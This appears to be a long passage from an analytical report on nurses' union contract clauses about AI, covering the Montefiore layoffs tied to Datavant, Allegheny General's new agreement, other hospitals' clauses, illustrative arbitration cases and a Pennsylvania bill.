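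Joe Solmonese, a senior vice president at Montefiore, called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and said the hospital always invests in new technology to benefit its patients. A spokesperson described the technology as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" (Bronx Times, *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, 2026). Montefiore also denied to Prism that it had replaced workers with Datavant. But it has not publicly explained who or what now does the nurses' work, so it is hard to see which part of the union's account is wrong.

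The nurses' main worry about patients is that software will mishandle unusual cases. Shuler said most of her cases were complex and did not "fit a template." The worry is plausible because an insurer's standard criteria are least useful for a patient with several illnesses and nowhere safe to go after discharge. Neither side appears to have published any results. The best evidence would be the share of claims that insurers denied before and after the change, and how often the hospital appealed and won. A fall in appeals would be a particularly bad sign, because it could mean no one was noticing the denials worth appealing.

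The union also objected to giving patients' records to Datavant, which it said could include their immigration status. It cited Datavant's past data breaches and what it called two partnerships with Palantir, a contractor for federal immigration enforcement. Montefiore said the program had no connection to Palantir, and the Bronx Times could not confirm a direct connection between Datavant and Palantir. The Bronx Times also reported that Datavant had agreed to pay $900 million over a breach, but the World Socialist Web Site gives the figure as $900,000, which is far more likely for a breach of the company's email.

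### Why the definition of AI matters

In its grievance, the union contends that Montefiore broke the contract by adopting Datavant for this work without meeting with the nurses about it. To win under the AI clause, the union would first have to convince an arbitrator that the clause applies, which depends on whether Datavant's service counts as "artificial intelligence technology."

The hospital has given the nurses different answers about whether Datavant uses AI. Ajita Mathew, who has worked at Montefiore for 20 years, told the Bronx Times that management had said Datavant was not AI. Hughes reports that executives now say they don't know exactly which technology the company uses, so the clause may not apply. If so, they had little basis for ruling out AI earlier. Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse and union leader at Montefiore, says the hospital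 has given the work to a company that "heavily uses A.I."

Mathew's account of the new process shows how much is still unclear. Managers told the nurses that "someone" would click on the necessary records in a patient's chart, which would then go to the insurer. They didn't explain whether that would be a nurse or a machine. The work could be done in at least three ways, and the clause might apply to only one of them:

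- A Datavant employee reads the chart and picks out the records. This is ordinary outsourcing, even if Datavant uses AI for other customers.
- A program follows fixed rules, such as always sending the admission note and the latest laboratory results. This is automation, but an arbitrator might not consider it AI.
- A model reads the chart, finds the passages that meet the insurer's criteria and perhaps drafts the argument for coverage. Almost anyone would call this AI.

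The same 12 nurses lose their jobs in each case. If the clause had covered any technology or contractor that takes over nurses' work, the union would not have to prove which of these Montefiore bought.

An arbitrator would start with the contract's definition of AI, if it has one. Otherwise, the arbitrator would probably consider the term's ordinary meaning and what the negotiators said about it during bargaining. Datavant's marketing would help the union, but it isn't conclusive, because a company that sells AI may also sell products without it, and vendors have good reasons to use the label loosely. *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, is even weaker evidence. It treats the replacement as a fact, but its explanation is machine-generated and draws on news coverage of the dispute.

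The union can use its legal right to information to demand the Datavant contract and a description of how the service works. Montefiore could not fully answer that demand by saying it doesn't know, since the Labor Board generally expects employers to make a reasonable effort to get relevant information from their contractors. An arbitrator may also be unsympathetic to a hospital that avoids its AI clause by not asking how a service it bought works.

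### What else the union has to prove

Even if the arbitrator decides that Datavant's service is AI, Montefiore could argue that "staffing" in the clause means the number of nurses caring for patients on the wards, and that utilization review doesn't count. It could also argue that its decision to use a contractor caused the job losses, whatever technology the contractor uses. The union would reply that the contractor could take over the work of 12 nurses only because of the technology. That reply is stronger if few people at Datavant are doing the work.

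Montefiore's description of the program as "nonclinical" supports its case under only part of the clause. A program that just handles paperwork probably doesn't interfere with patient care, but the wording on staffing, as Hughes quotes it, makes no exception for nonclinical software. The description also fits some of the nurses' work better than the rest, since sending records to an insurer is paperwork, but deciding whether a denial is medically wrong and arguing against it takes clinical knowledge. If Montefiore has kept someone to evaluate and contest denials, it could strengthen its case by identifying them.

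Denying that the service is AI could also hurt Montefiore on a different legal question. If people at an outside company now do the same work the nurses did, the case starts to resemble *Fibreboard*, the Supreme Court's 1964 decision on contracting out. The union might then have a claim before the Labor Board even without an AI clause, unless its contract already lets Montefiore contract out such work. But a union has only six months to file a charge, and six months from the May 28 letters ended in late November.

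If the union wins the grievance, the remedy may be small. Montefiore's main duty under the clause is to meet, so an arbitrator could order it only to hold the meeting. The union can argue that a meeting held after the layoffs can't "avoid" them, so the arbitrator should restore the 12 jobs, with back pay, until Montefiore has held a real discussion. But after that discussion, the hospital could probably eliminate the jobs again. The nurses would gain some months of pay and a chance to propose alternatives, such as Shuler's idea of keeping a nurse on the final review.

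No ruling had been reported by early December, nearly five months after the jobs ended, which isn't unusual for a grievance. But while the nurses wait, some will take other jobs and Montefiore will rely more on Datavant, which would make an order to restore the old department harder to carry out.

### The critics on the left

Some of the sharpest criticism of the New York contracts came from the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication hostile to the leaders of established unions. Its objections began before the layoffs. *NYSNA holds snap vote on second sellout agreement for NewYork-Presbyterian nurses* (Schreiber, 2026) argued that the union's silence about the details and its rush to a vote showed that the second deal was no better than the first. After the vote, *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026) predicted that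 nurses would soon be fighting management over the same issues, including staffing.

In July the site wrote that the Montefiore layoffs "prove the signed agreement contains no meaningful measures" against AI. NYSNA doesn't appear to have answered this claim directly, but in the union's July statement Kalathil called the layoffs "a violation of the contract that we recently won by going on strike." On that view, the contract does protect the nurses, and Montefiore ignored it. Shirley Aldebol, who chairs the City Council's labor committee, took a similar view and called on Montefiore to hold the "meaningful discussion" that she said the contract required.

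The critics are right that the clause didn't save the jobs, and its published wording doesn't prohibit Montefiore from replacing nurses with software. In February, the union publicly described its AI terms only as "safeguards", a word that suggests more than a duty to meet. But the layoffs alone don't prove that the clause is worthless. Employers can break a contract provision and later have to pay for it, as Mount Sinai did with its staffing rules. The critics will have a much stronger case if the arbitrator finds that the clause doesn't cover Datavant, or orders only a meeting.

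The dispute has made the 12 nurses a national example. LaborPress' *Twelve Laid Off NYSNA-Represented Nurses At Montefiore Hospital In The Bronx*, summarizing a report in the Guardian, describes their layoff as one of the first related to AI that National Nurses United has dealt with. Activists planned rallies at hospitals and clinics across the country for September 4, including one at Montefiore, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026). They demanded limits on AI and also a single-payer health system, which a hospital contract could not deliver.

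### Munson and Brooklyn Methodist

Two other hospitals agreed to AI terms before Allegheny General did. The first was Munson, in Traverse City, Michigan, where the nurses' union reached a tentative agreement in June 2026. The Michigan Nurses Association said the agreement included guardrails on AI and technology, but the wording doesn't appear to be public.

Munson's nurses raised the issue unusually early. The hospital had not yet bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic software for nursing, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). James Walker, a nurse on the bargaining committee, gave the example of a badly fitted blood pressure cuff. If software copies the reading into the chart without a nurse checking it, he said, the wrong number could lead to a wrong decision. The union's president, Laura Nilsson, said the nurses expected new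 technology and wanted it to benefit them and their patients, but didn't want it to replace their judgment or take jobs.

Jenn Standfest, Munson's chief nursing officer, said AI could reduce the administrative work that contributes to burnout, and that the hospital wanted to respect its clinicians' experience and use technology where it made sense. The two sides' stated aims were close, which may be easier before a hospital has paid for a product or a nurse has lost a job. But negotiators who bargain this early have to write rules for tools they haven't seen, so they tend to use general terms. As at Montefiore, the two sides may later have to argue about what those terms cover.

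Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University, told the station that hospital managers often choose technology and give it to nurses who had no part in designing it. He also said nurses need to know a tool's error rate. A right to review tools before the hospital uses them would help with both problems. The station reported that nurses at one New York hospital, which it did not name, won such a right in 2025. The published terms of the Montefiore clause do not include one.

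The second deal was at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist Hospital, whose nurses weren't part of the winter strike because their contract didn't expire until April. On August 28, members ratified a three-year contract covering nearly 1,600 nurses. Its AI safeguards include provisions to protect nurses' clinical judgment, according to NYSNA (2026). The union's summary doesn't mention any protection against layoffs, although the vote came less than seven weeks after the Montefiore jobs ended. The contract may contain one, but the union would have had good reason to announce it after losing 12 jobs to what it considers AI.

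The Brooklyn Methodist nurses also won a change to arbitration that could matter as much as the AI terms. In August 2024 they took the hospital to arbitration over understaffing in four units that care for mothers, babies and children. Two years later, according to the union, the hospital's legal maneuvers were still delaying the hearing. The new contract prevents the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a practice the union says had significantly slowed the process. But the union lists that change under staffing, so it may not speed up a grievance about AI.

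## The Allegheny General contract, August to December 2026

On August 31, three days after the Brooklyn Methodist vote and the day before their own contract talks began, dozens of Allegheny General nurses and nurse practitioners rallied in the park across from their hospital. The nurses complained about staffing, and no published account of the rally mentions AI. Eight weeks later they ratified a contract that included an AI agreement. Neither side has publicly explained how the agreement came to be in the contract, and its wording doesn't appear to be public.

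### What the nurses asked for

Jeff Perry, a nurse who fills in across ten units, told Goldstein that he sometimes had six heart attack and stroke patients, when the national standard was four. On other days he helped in the step-down unit, one level below intensive care, with patients the intensive care unit had no room for.

Annale Yobbi, a flight nurse who heads the union's chapter at the hospital, blamed low forecasts. She said the hospital had budgeted for 395 patients a day in 2024, 401 in 2025 and 417 in 2026, but that the actual number was "significantly higher," without giving a figure. She also said the hospital would need dozens more nurses each day to comply with the ratios already in the contract.

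That is a large shortfall. If "dozens" means 24 nurses a day, or 12 on each of two 12-hour shifts, the 12 nurses on each shift could care for 48 patients at four patients per nurse. If low forecasts explained the whole shortfall, the hospital would have had about 465 patients a day, 11% or 12% more than it had budgeted for. Unfilled jobs or sicker patients could also account for some of it. The network didn't respond directly to the staffing complaints, so outsiders can't check Yobbi's claim.

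The nurses also wanted the hospital to keep its experienced staff. Bobbi Jean Ozanick, who works on a stroke unit, said veterans were leaving despite the $40 starting wage the union won in 2023. Some wanted a better balance between work and home, and some worried about safety at work. Ozanick asked for investment in "seniority loyalty retention."

About 100 nurses held a second rally on October 9, four days before the old contract was due to expire. Kelsey Madden, a nurse and former software engineer on the bargaining committee, told Joesbury that the two sides had settled some issues but not the "big-ticket items." AI may have been one of the settled issues, but no one has confirmed it.

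On October 15 the nurses authorized a strike with a 99% vote. Emily Guckert, a neurosurgery nurse, told WPXI that the network was opening more operating rooms without adding staff, while many experienced operating-room nurses were leaving. The union made three broad demands: staffing based on the number of beds in the hospital rather than projected patient volume, pay that would keep experienced nurses, and protection of benefits. It argued the network could afford them, citing $160 million in profits so far that year and $2 billion at its parent company. The network replied that it preferred to keep discussions at the bargaining table, and it doesn't appear to have published any proposals.

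By then the nurses had extended the old contract to October 30 and planned an informational picket for October 29. Ten days' notice would have allowed a strike on October 26, but an extension normally keeps the union's no-strike promise in force, so the nurses probably couldn't have walked out before October 31. They ratified the new contract three days before the planned picket.

The union had told PublicSource about its worries over AI months before the talks. The Montefiore layoffs in July gave it a concrete example, although a different union represents those nurses. But the demands that news outlets reported from the two rallies and the strike vote did not include AI. The union may have raised it only during negotiations, or the hospital may have agreed to the clause with little resistance. It isn't known what, if anything, the nurses gave up in exchange.

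### What the contract provides

The published terms come from the union, mostly through Goldstein's report on the ratification. The network's statement gives no details.

| Subject | What nurses had asked for publicly | What the union says they got |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Enough nurses for the actual number of beds | Higher staffing levels across units |
| Pay | Raises that keep experienced nurses and reward everyone | $35 million for wages and an average raise of nearly 16% over three years, with at least $8 more an hour for nurses licensed for more than five years |
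| Benefits | Affordable health care, time off and secure retirement | Protected health benefits, safeguards for the pension and retirement savings plan, and no cut in paid time off |
| Schedules | No reported demand | A commitment to end forced rotating shifts |
| AI | No reported demand | The hospital's first AI agreement |

The average raise is smaller than the 23% in the 2023 contract but larger than the roughly 12% that New York's nurses won after their strike. The union's summary doesn't give the period that the $35 million covers. If it covers all three years, the raises come to about $23,000 per nurse in total and would cost just under $12 million a year, or about 7% of the profit the union attributed to the network.

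The $8 minimum addresses Ozanick's complaint fairly directly. For a nurse with six years' experience who makes $44 an hour, it is a raise of at least 18%. A colleague who makes $60 is guaranteed only 13%, so the minimum gives the largest percentage raises to nurses whose pay had stayed close to the starting rate.

Forced rotating shifts require a nurse to switch between days and nights within a single work week. Ending them could also help the hospital keep nurses, who have little time to adjust their sleep when they switch. The union calls ending the rotations a commitment, and the published summary gives no date by which they must stop.

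The staffing terms are harder to judge. The union says staffing will rise to keep up with the number of patients, but the published summary doesn't list the units or the numbers. Nor does it specify whether the hospital lowered the ratios, promised to hire more nurses or agreed to stop budgeting from projections. A lower ratio would reduce the number of patients each nurse is supposed to have, but Yobbi complained in August that the hospital wasn't meeting the ratios it already had. More hiring would address that complaint even if the ratios stayed the same.

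The dispute over projections might also involve forecasting software. Neither side has said how Allegheny General makes its projections or whether the AI agreement covers them.

### What is public about the AI agreement

The union described the AI clause in a single line, as Goldstein listed it, as the hospital's "first-ever agreement on artificial intelligence to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment." The line comes after health benefits, pensions and paid time off in the list of terms.

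That line gives the agreement's purpose but not its terms. It could describe either a ban on using software to raise the number of patients per nurse or a promise to meet with the union if that happened. It includes no definition of AI, and it leaves out whether the hospital must give notice of new tools, whether nurses can refuse them, whether the agreement covers nurses who don't work at the bedside, and what an arbitrator could order if the hospital broke the agreement.

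In summarizing its agreements with the University of California and Montefiore, the union suggested stronger protections than the published wording provides. The Pittsburgh agreement could be stronger or weaker than either.

Federal law entitles any nurse covered by the contract to get a copy from the union. It doesn't require the union or a private hospital to publish the contract, and neither the union nor Allegheny General appears to have done so.

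The network's statement on the deal doesn't mention AI or staffing, although staffing was the main dispute. It says the network is "extremely pleased" with the contract and that the contract reflects a commitment to competitive wages and benefits. *Allegheny General nurses approve deal with 23% average raises*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quoted a 2023 hospital statement that opened with nearly the same words. The network seems to have reused that statement, so the omission of AI probably doesn't mean that it disagrees with the union about what the AI agreement means. But the network hasn't publicly confirmed the union's description either, and an arbitrator may one day have to decide what the two sides intended.

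The union put little emphasis on AI at first. Yobbi's ratification statement praised the investment in staffing, the retention of nurses and the protection of benefits. At a rally on October 28, the union said, "We achieved exactly what we set out to achieve," and turned to supporting the nurses at Magee-Womens Hospital. The AI agreement first got its own headline on November 2, when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette presented it as one of several recent contracts reflecting health workers' growing concern about AI in medical decisions.

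### In what sense it was a first

The Post-Gazette's page title begins with "A first," which readers could easily take to mean the first AI clause for nurses anywhere. The union claims only that this is Allegheny General's first agreement on AI, and nothing public contradicts that.

Nurses elsewhere had such clauses about two years earlier. In October 2024, Becker's Hospital Review reported AI protections at 17 HCA hospitals, and nurses in California, New York and Michigan later got similar protections. The Pittsburgh agreement may be the first for hospital nurses in Pennsylvania, but the union doesn't appear to have claimed this, and an earlier clause in an unpublished contract is hard to rule out.

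Allegheny General's contract had also dealt with technology before. The 2003 language on the subject favored the hospital, so if later contracts kept it, it could matter a good deal whether the new agreement replaces that language or was added to it.

### The talks at Magee-Womens Hospital

Allegheny General's nurses expect their contract to influence the one at UPMC Magee-Womens Hospital, across the river. About 60 advanced practitioners at Magee, such as nurse practitioners and nurse-midwives, voted to join SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania a month after Magee's nurses did. TribLive reported that the two groups began bargaining for separate contracts in January 2026.

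Their main proposal, which they gave UPMC on March 10, is a set of staffing ratios. *Nurses propose staffing ratios at UPMC hospital*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists one nurse for each woman in labor or being induced, one for every one or two newborns in intensive care, and one for every three healthy mother-and-baby pairs. According to TribLive, no nurse on the medical-surgical unit would have more than five patients. The proposals also cover the emergency department, adult intensive care, oncology, lactation consultants and outpatient clinics. Many of the limits come from professional organizations such as the Association of Women's Health, Obstetric and Neonatal Nurses.

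Nurses could enforce the ratios through grievances and arbitration, much as at Allegheny General. If UPMC agreed, Magee would be its first hospital in western Pennsylvania with enforceable ratios.

UPMC opposes the plan. It told Becker's that safe staffing depends on "clinical judgment and unit-specific needs, not one-size-fits-all ratios." It also argued that ratios do nothing about the nursing shortage and can force a hospital to close beds and turn patients away.

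The first objection is weaker at Magee than it would be at a general hospital, because the proposal already sets different limits for a woman in labor, a sick newborn, and a healthy mother and baby. These limits account for much of the difference in the care they need, but not all of it, since one labor may be far more complicated than another.

The concern about closed beds is more serious. Magee delivers more than 10,000 babies a year, just under half of all births in Allegheny County, so patients it couldn't take would put a heavy load on other hospitals. It averages about 27 births a day, and if births came at random, about one day in 20 would have 37 or more. Scheduled inductions and cesareans make the numbers steadier, but a hospital that promised one nurse per woman in labor would still need many nurses on call for its busiest days, and UPMC would have to pay for them. The nurses answer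 that a woman in labor needs the same attention on a busy day, and that UPMC can afford to provide it. TribLive put UPMC's operating gain for 2025 at $286 million.

UPMC and the union both appeal to clinical judgment, but for opposite purposes. UPMC presents judgment as an alternative to ratios, with nurses and their managers adjusting staffing as conditions change. At Allegheny General, the union says the AI agreement protects both judgment and ratios. A nurse's judgment that she has too many patients doesn't help her much if a manager can overrule it, and a ratio gives her a limit that the manager has to respect. But she still needs judgment to recognize which of her patients is getting worse.

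AI doesn't seem to be a major issue in the Magee talks. PublicSource described the nurses as seeking staffing ratios rather than AI as the answer to the staff shortage, and published accounts of their proposals don't mention an AI clause. The two sides had reached 17 tentative agreements by November, but neither has published a list, so one could concern technology. If the Magee nurses want to copy Allegheny General's AI agreement, they could adopt its protection for clinical judgment right away, but they would have to win ratios before an agreement could protect those ratios.

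On November 19 scores of people, including nurses from four other UPMC hospitals, rallied in Oakland, the neighborhood around Magee, to press UPMC to bargain faster. Yobbi was the master of ceremonies. According to Goldstein, she told the crowd that UPMC feared a good contract at Magee would lead nurses at its other hospitals to ask for the same standards, and that UPMC was right to expect this. She also described how nurses at Allegheny General and West Penn had built on each other's gains in successive contracts.

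The Magee nurses accused UPMC of running an anti-union campaign and of delaying its answers on important topics. Gabi Lukac, a pre-operation nurse, said the nurses had presented all their proposals months earlier and had since heard "excuse after excuse." Paul Wood, UPMC's spokesman, said UPMC was committed to bargaining in good faith and had attended more than 40 sessions since January. He said the staffing discussion was productive and would continue on November 30.

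The day after that session was due to take place, the nurses' union accused UPMC of violating federal law by committing unfair labor practices during the negotiations (WPXI, *Magee nurses file charges against UPMC*, 2026). Forty sessions don't by themselves prove that UPMC bargained in good faith, because an employer can attend every meeting and still refuse to bargain seriously. First contracts often take more than a year, so slow progress doesn't prove bad faith. A regional office of the National Labor Relations Board will investigate the charges and dismiss them if it finds no merit. If it finds merit and the parties don't settle, it will issue a complaint for a judge to hear.

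## What the clause can and cannot prevent

Outsiders know the Allegheny General agreement only from the union's one-line description. They can still estimate what it covers by comparing that line with AI clauses whose terms are better known, and by considering how it would apply to particular disputes.

Many other union contracts contain technology clauses that can be compared with this one. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) collects provisions from more than 175 agreements, drawn from a review of over 500 contracts. Many contracts still refer only to "technology" in general, but Kresge, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told Technical.ly that newer agreements are more specific and more closely tied to how particular systems work on the job. Equitable Growth (2026) includes nurses among the workers whose unions are bargaining over such technology.

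### From discussion to consent

The weakest kind of clause commits the employer to little more than discussion. In Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence*, the university rejects a union's proposed AI language and keeps the right to use AI "in its sole discretion." The union may raise concerns at an existing committee. If AI directly affects working conditions, Harvard will discuss it and will bargain over the effects "to the extent required" by federal labor law, which it would have to do anyway. Agreeing to this may even have weakened the union's position, because wording as explicit as "sole discretion" can waive the right to bargain over the decision to use AI. The wording probably came from management, since it already appears in an earlier draft marked as the university's, Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

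A proposal from the 2025 negotiations at Kaleida Health, a hospital system in Buffalo, New York, offers more. Under 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), Kaleida would notify its unions 120 days before buying new AI, "when practicable," and give them reasonable access to staff who understand the technology. It would also share relevant data and bargain over the effects on workers. But it would keep the right to choose what to buy without bargaining.

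The table arranges the main types from weakest to strongest.

| Type of clause | Example | What the employer must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion only | Harvard's memorandum | Discuss concerns about AI | Management remains free to act |
| Notice and information | The Kaleida proposal from 1199SEIU | Give notice before a purchase and share data | The union can't stop the purchase |
| Joint committee | Kaiser's national task force | Present its plans and hear recommendations | The committee can't block a project |
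| Protection of judgment | The University of California's Article 42 | Keep technology from limiting nurses' clinical judgment | No fixed staffing level or guarantee against layoffs |
| Protection of jobs | Kaiser's older employment and income security agreement | Protect workers' employment and income when technology changes their work | Little control over how the remaining staff use the technology |
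| Union consent | Mission Hospital's 2024 contract, by the union's account in Healthcare Brew | Get the union's approval before using AI | Hard to apply to updates of existing software |

Some clauses could fit in more than one row. The "say" in new technology that Becker's Hospital Review reported at 17 HCA hospitals could mean anything from a discussion to a committee. At Northwell's South Shore University Hospital on Long Island, nurses won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, called this a first for nurses' union contracts in the state. A right of review could amount to notice or come close to consent, depending on what happens if the nurses object.

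The order is also approximate. A firm 120-day deadline, which an arbitrator can check against a calendar, may be worth more to nurses than a vague promise to respect their judgment.

As the union describes it, Allegheny General's clause is one of those that protect nurses' judgment, and it also includes a promise about staffing ratios. The University of California's article has no such promise. The union hasn't claimed to have won notice, a committee, job guarantees or a veto.

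The four cases below are illustrative, and none describes an event at Allegheny General. They assume that the clause only protects ratios and clinical judgment, and that nurses earn $50 an hour and work 12-hour shifts at the bedside.

### Illustrative case 1: five nurses for 24 patients

A ward has 24 patients and a ratio of one nurse to four patients, so it needs six nurses. Staffing software calculates from the patients' charts that five would be enough, and the manager sends one nurse home. Four of the remaining five now have five patients each.

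The union should win this case and could probably win on the ratio alone. It would only have to prove how many patients each nurse had, which the assignment sheet records. It wouldn't need to know how the software worked. The AI clause would matter if the hospital claimed that the software justified a new ratio, as the 2003 contract might have allowed, or counted a nurse watching by video as the sixth nurse.

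Much would depend on whether the ratio is a limit for each nurse at all times or an average. If the ward had 24 patients for half the shift and 16 for the other half, five nurses would average four patients each. The hospital could say it had complied, even though the ward was short a nurse for half the shift.

Software could also reduce staffing without breaking any ratio. Suppose the 24 patients are in a step-down unit, where the ratio is one to three, so the unit needs eight nurses. If the software rates all of them well enough for a general ward, where the ratio is one to four, the hospital needs only six. To challenge this, the union would need wording that lets clinicians decide a patient's level of care. The promise to protect clinical judgment might be enough if nurses had objected in writing at the time. But the union would have to prove that the patients needed step-down care, which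 takes charts and expert testimony.

When five nurses work a shift that requires six, an arbitrator could order the hospital to follow the ratio and divide the missing nurse's pay among the five. That is $600 for the shift, or $120 each. If the union could prove only half of the short shifts, the hospital would still keep half of what it had saved. The award would then have to be twice the missing pay to remove the incentive to understaff, and arbitrators rarely impose penalties unless the contract provides for them.

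### Illustrative case 2: one remote watcher for six patients

Six confused patients on several wards each have a sitter in the room. The hospital installs cameras, assigns one remote watcher to all six, and removes the sitters. Each nurse has as many patients as before.

The clause probably wouldn't prevent this, because the sitters don't count toward the ratio. If they are nursing assistants, they also belong to a different bargaining unit and would have to rely on their own contract.

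The nurses would still have more work. If the watcher called a nurse to a patient's room ten times in a shift, and each visit took six minutes, the wards would lose an hour of nursing that staffing ratios don't measure. Kane complained that even some nurses had repeated managers' argument that virtual nursing can solve overwork and understaffing.

The union would have its best chance of enforcing the clause when a manager refuses a nurse's request. Suppose a nurse asks for a sitter because a patient has twice pulled out his intravenous line, and the manager refuses because the software rates the patient as low risk. The refusal may violate the clause if the clause protects nurses' decisions about care. But if it protects only their assessments, the hospital could accept that the patient is at risk and still decline to pay for a sitter. A clause that required a person at the bedside whenever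 a nurse asked for one would clearly prohibit the refusal.

The union would want a log of refused requests and of the watcher's calls. Fall rates would be weaker evidence, at least at first. At three falls per 1,000 patient-days, six patients would have about one fall every two months, so even a doubling would take a long time to detect. Patients who need sitters fall more often than that, but six patients is still a small sample.

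Even if the union won, the nurses might receive no money, because they hadn't lost any wages. An arbitrator would more likely order the hospital to honor nurses' requests in the future.

### Illustrative case 3: a warning for overriding an alert

An alert flags a patient for possible sepsis. The nurse examines him, concludes that his fast heartbeat comes from pain after surgery, and doesn't start the hospital's sepsis procedure. Her manager gives her a written warning.

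The clause would probably add the most in discipline cases, where the hospital normally has to prove just cause, by giving the nurse a second defense. Most patients whom Epic's updated sepsis model flagged in tests didn't develop sepsis, so a nurse who doubts an alert will be right more often than not. That doesn't excuse ignoring alerts, because missing a real case can be fatal, and a nurse who never went to the patient's room would have no clinical judgment to defend.

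The hospital would probably argue that it disciplined the nurse for breaking a procedure, such as failing to record her reasons within ten minutes, not for disagreeing with the software. The word "solely" can help an employer make such an argument. The Kaleida proposal in 1199SEIU's document would bar the employer from using AI "solely" to monitor employees or impose discipline. A manager who read the software's report and then signed the warning could say that AI wasn't the only basis for it. Stronger wording would prohibit discipline for any reasonable, documented clinical decision that differs from the software's output.

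The nurse's notes would be her best evidence, along with the alert log and the hospital's treatment of other nurses who had overridden alerts. If the patient turned out to have sepsis, the arbitrator should still judge her decision by what she knew at the time, though the outcome would make her case harder to win.

A successful grievance would remove the warning from her file. If the hospital had suspended her for two weeks, she could recover about $3,600 for six missed shifts. But the clause can do little about indirect pressure. Colleagues who saw the warning might start following alerts they doubted, and they would have no grounds for a grievance.

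### Illustrative case 4: software takes over a desk job

The hospital buys software that reads charts for insurers, then eliminates the job of a utilization review nurse. Like the 12 nurses at Montefiore, she has no assigned patients.

If she belongs to the bargaining unit, she can ask the union to file a grievance, but a clause limited to ratios and clinical judgment probably wouldn't protect her job. No ratio applies to her, and the hospital can say it isn't overruling her judgment, since it no longer asks for it. The union could answer that deciding whether to contest an insurer's denial takes clinical judgment, which software shouldn't replace. That argument might persuade an arbitrator to keep a nurse on difficult cases, but probably not to save every job in the department.

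To protect the job, the contract would need wording on layoffs, and the exact wording would matter. The Kaleida proposal allows bargaining over severance for a worker who loses her job "solely as a result" of AI. A hospital that also cited a budget shortfall could deny that AI was the only cause. The same proposal requires the employer to prioritize retraining if AI "may lead to" displacement, a condition that is far easier to prove. A clause on job losses that technology causes "in whole or in part" would avoid most arguments about cause, as well as a dispute like Montefiore's over what counts as AI.

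Union negotiators at Kaiser also warned that an employer could redesign a job around AI, give it a new title and treat it as nonunion work. According to Kochan and colleagues, the negotiators wanted a union to keep representing the people in such jobs.

The union would look for purchasing documents that predicted salary savings, and for records of who or what handled the charts afterward. Under a firm job guarantee, an arbitrator could reinstate the nurse with back pay, about $52,000 for six months of full-time work. If the hospital's only violation was failing to bargain over the effects of the layoff, the Labor Board's usual minimum of two weeks' pay would come to about $4,000. Ordinary seniority rights might get her another position at the hospital, perhaps on a bedside night shift she had left years earlier.

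### Objections to regulating AI by contract

The clause binds only the employer that signed the contract. About one in five American registered nurses has a union contract, and even fewer have staffing ratios for an AI clause to protect. Becker's Hospital Review lists Allegheny General, along with Temple University Hospital and Einstein Medical Center in Philadelphia, among the "handful" of Pennsylvania hospitals whose union contracts include staffing limits.

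Other employers can copy a clause voluntarily, as Pittsburgh hospitals did with wages when they were competing for the same nurses. But AI protections are less visible to job applicants than a $40 starting wage, so competition will probably spread them more slowly. Kochan and colleagues think nonunion employers could adopt methods like Kaiser's, but they question whether workers' advice would have much influence without a union or another collective voice. They cite European works councils, elected bodies that employers must consult before introducing new technology. A similar requirement in the United States would take a change in the law.

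Contracts also change more slowly than software. Allegheny General's runs for three years, and if a vendor updated its product every three months, the hospital would install about 12 updates before the contract expired. The Kaleida proposal would require 120 days' notice before the employer purchases new AI, so it might not cover an update that adds a prediction to software the hospital already owns. Management may also be unaware of some updates, given that Kaiser's managers doubted they could list the AI already in use.

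Naming particular products would make this problem worse, since the names would soon be out of date. Regulating the results would work better. A rule that no software may give a nurse a fifth patient applies to this year's version and the next. For effects that nurses can't see, such as a change in how a program scores patients, the contract could require notice of any update that alters the program's recommendations. The hospital would have to get that information from its vendors, and could add that requirement to their contracts at renewal.

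Hospitals' strongest objection is that negotiations could delay tools that help patients and staff. *House Committee Hearing Focuses on AI in Health Care* (2025), from Pennsylvania's hospital association (HAP), quotes a prediction that AI would save clinicians 400,000 hours that year. That is roughly the working time of 200 full-time employees, though the hours could be spread across thousands of people, with too few saved per person to replace anyone. If a tool also saves lives, as the CONCERN trial suggests one warning system does, a delay of several months could lead to preventable deaths.

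Speed was also the interest that Kaiser's managers raised most often. They doubted that busy union representatives could quickly evaluate unfamiliar technology, and some thought procurement specialists should have the main say in choosing it. Kochan and colleagues reply that excluding workers also causes delays. Union members described some tools that Kaiser had bought without asking them and others on which managers had asked for their advice but not used it. The researchers expect that a rollout imposed from above, without drawing on what workers know, will very likely meet resistance, require expensive redesign and take longer to produce benefits. They also note that when Kaiser introduced electronic records, workers valued help from "peer advisors", union colleagues trained in the new system.

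That reply is plausible, particularly for software that has to fit into a nurse's routine. But much of the evidence for it is the experience of union members who were asking for a larger role, and Kaiser's agreement is too new to provide a test. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without early involvement, counting both the weeks spent on consultation and the weeks saved on repairs.

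The objection also applies to some clauses much more than others. A union veto could keep out a good tool indefinitely. A notice period need not delay a tool if it runs while the hospital negotiates the price and checks security. Protection for staffing ratios and nurses' judgment, which is all the union says it won at Allegheny General, requires no delay. The hospital could start using a new sepsis model immediately, as long as nurses kept the same patient limits and could disagree with its output.

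### What a Pennsylvania law would add

A state law could cover every hospital, including those without unions. The Pennsylvania House passed such a bill, House Bill 1925, by 144 to 59 on September 30, 2026, with support from dozens of Republicans (LegiScan, *PA HB1925*). The bill went to a Senate committee on October 14. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it before the session ended, so supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

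The AI bill's main sponsor was Arvind Venkat, the emergency physician who had voted against statewide staffing ratios in 2023. KYW Newsradio's *AI health care regulation bill advances out of Pennsylvania House committee* reports that he had seen the value of AI in his own practice but thought it posed a challenge that earlier technology had not. Sponsoring the bill was consistent with his 2023 vote, because it wouldn't have set the number of nurses hospitals had to schedule.

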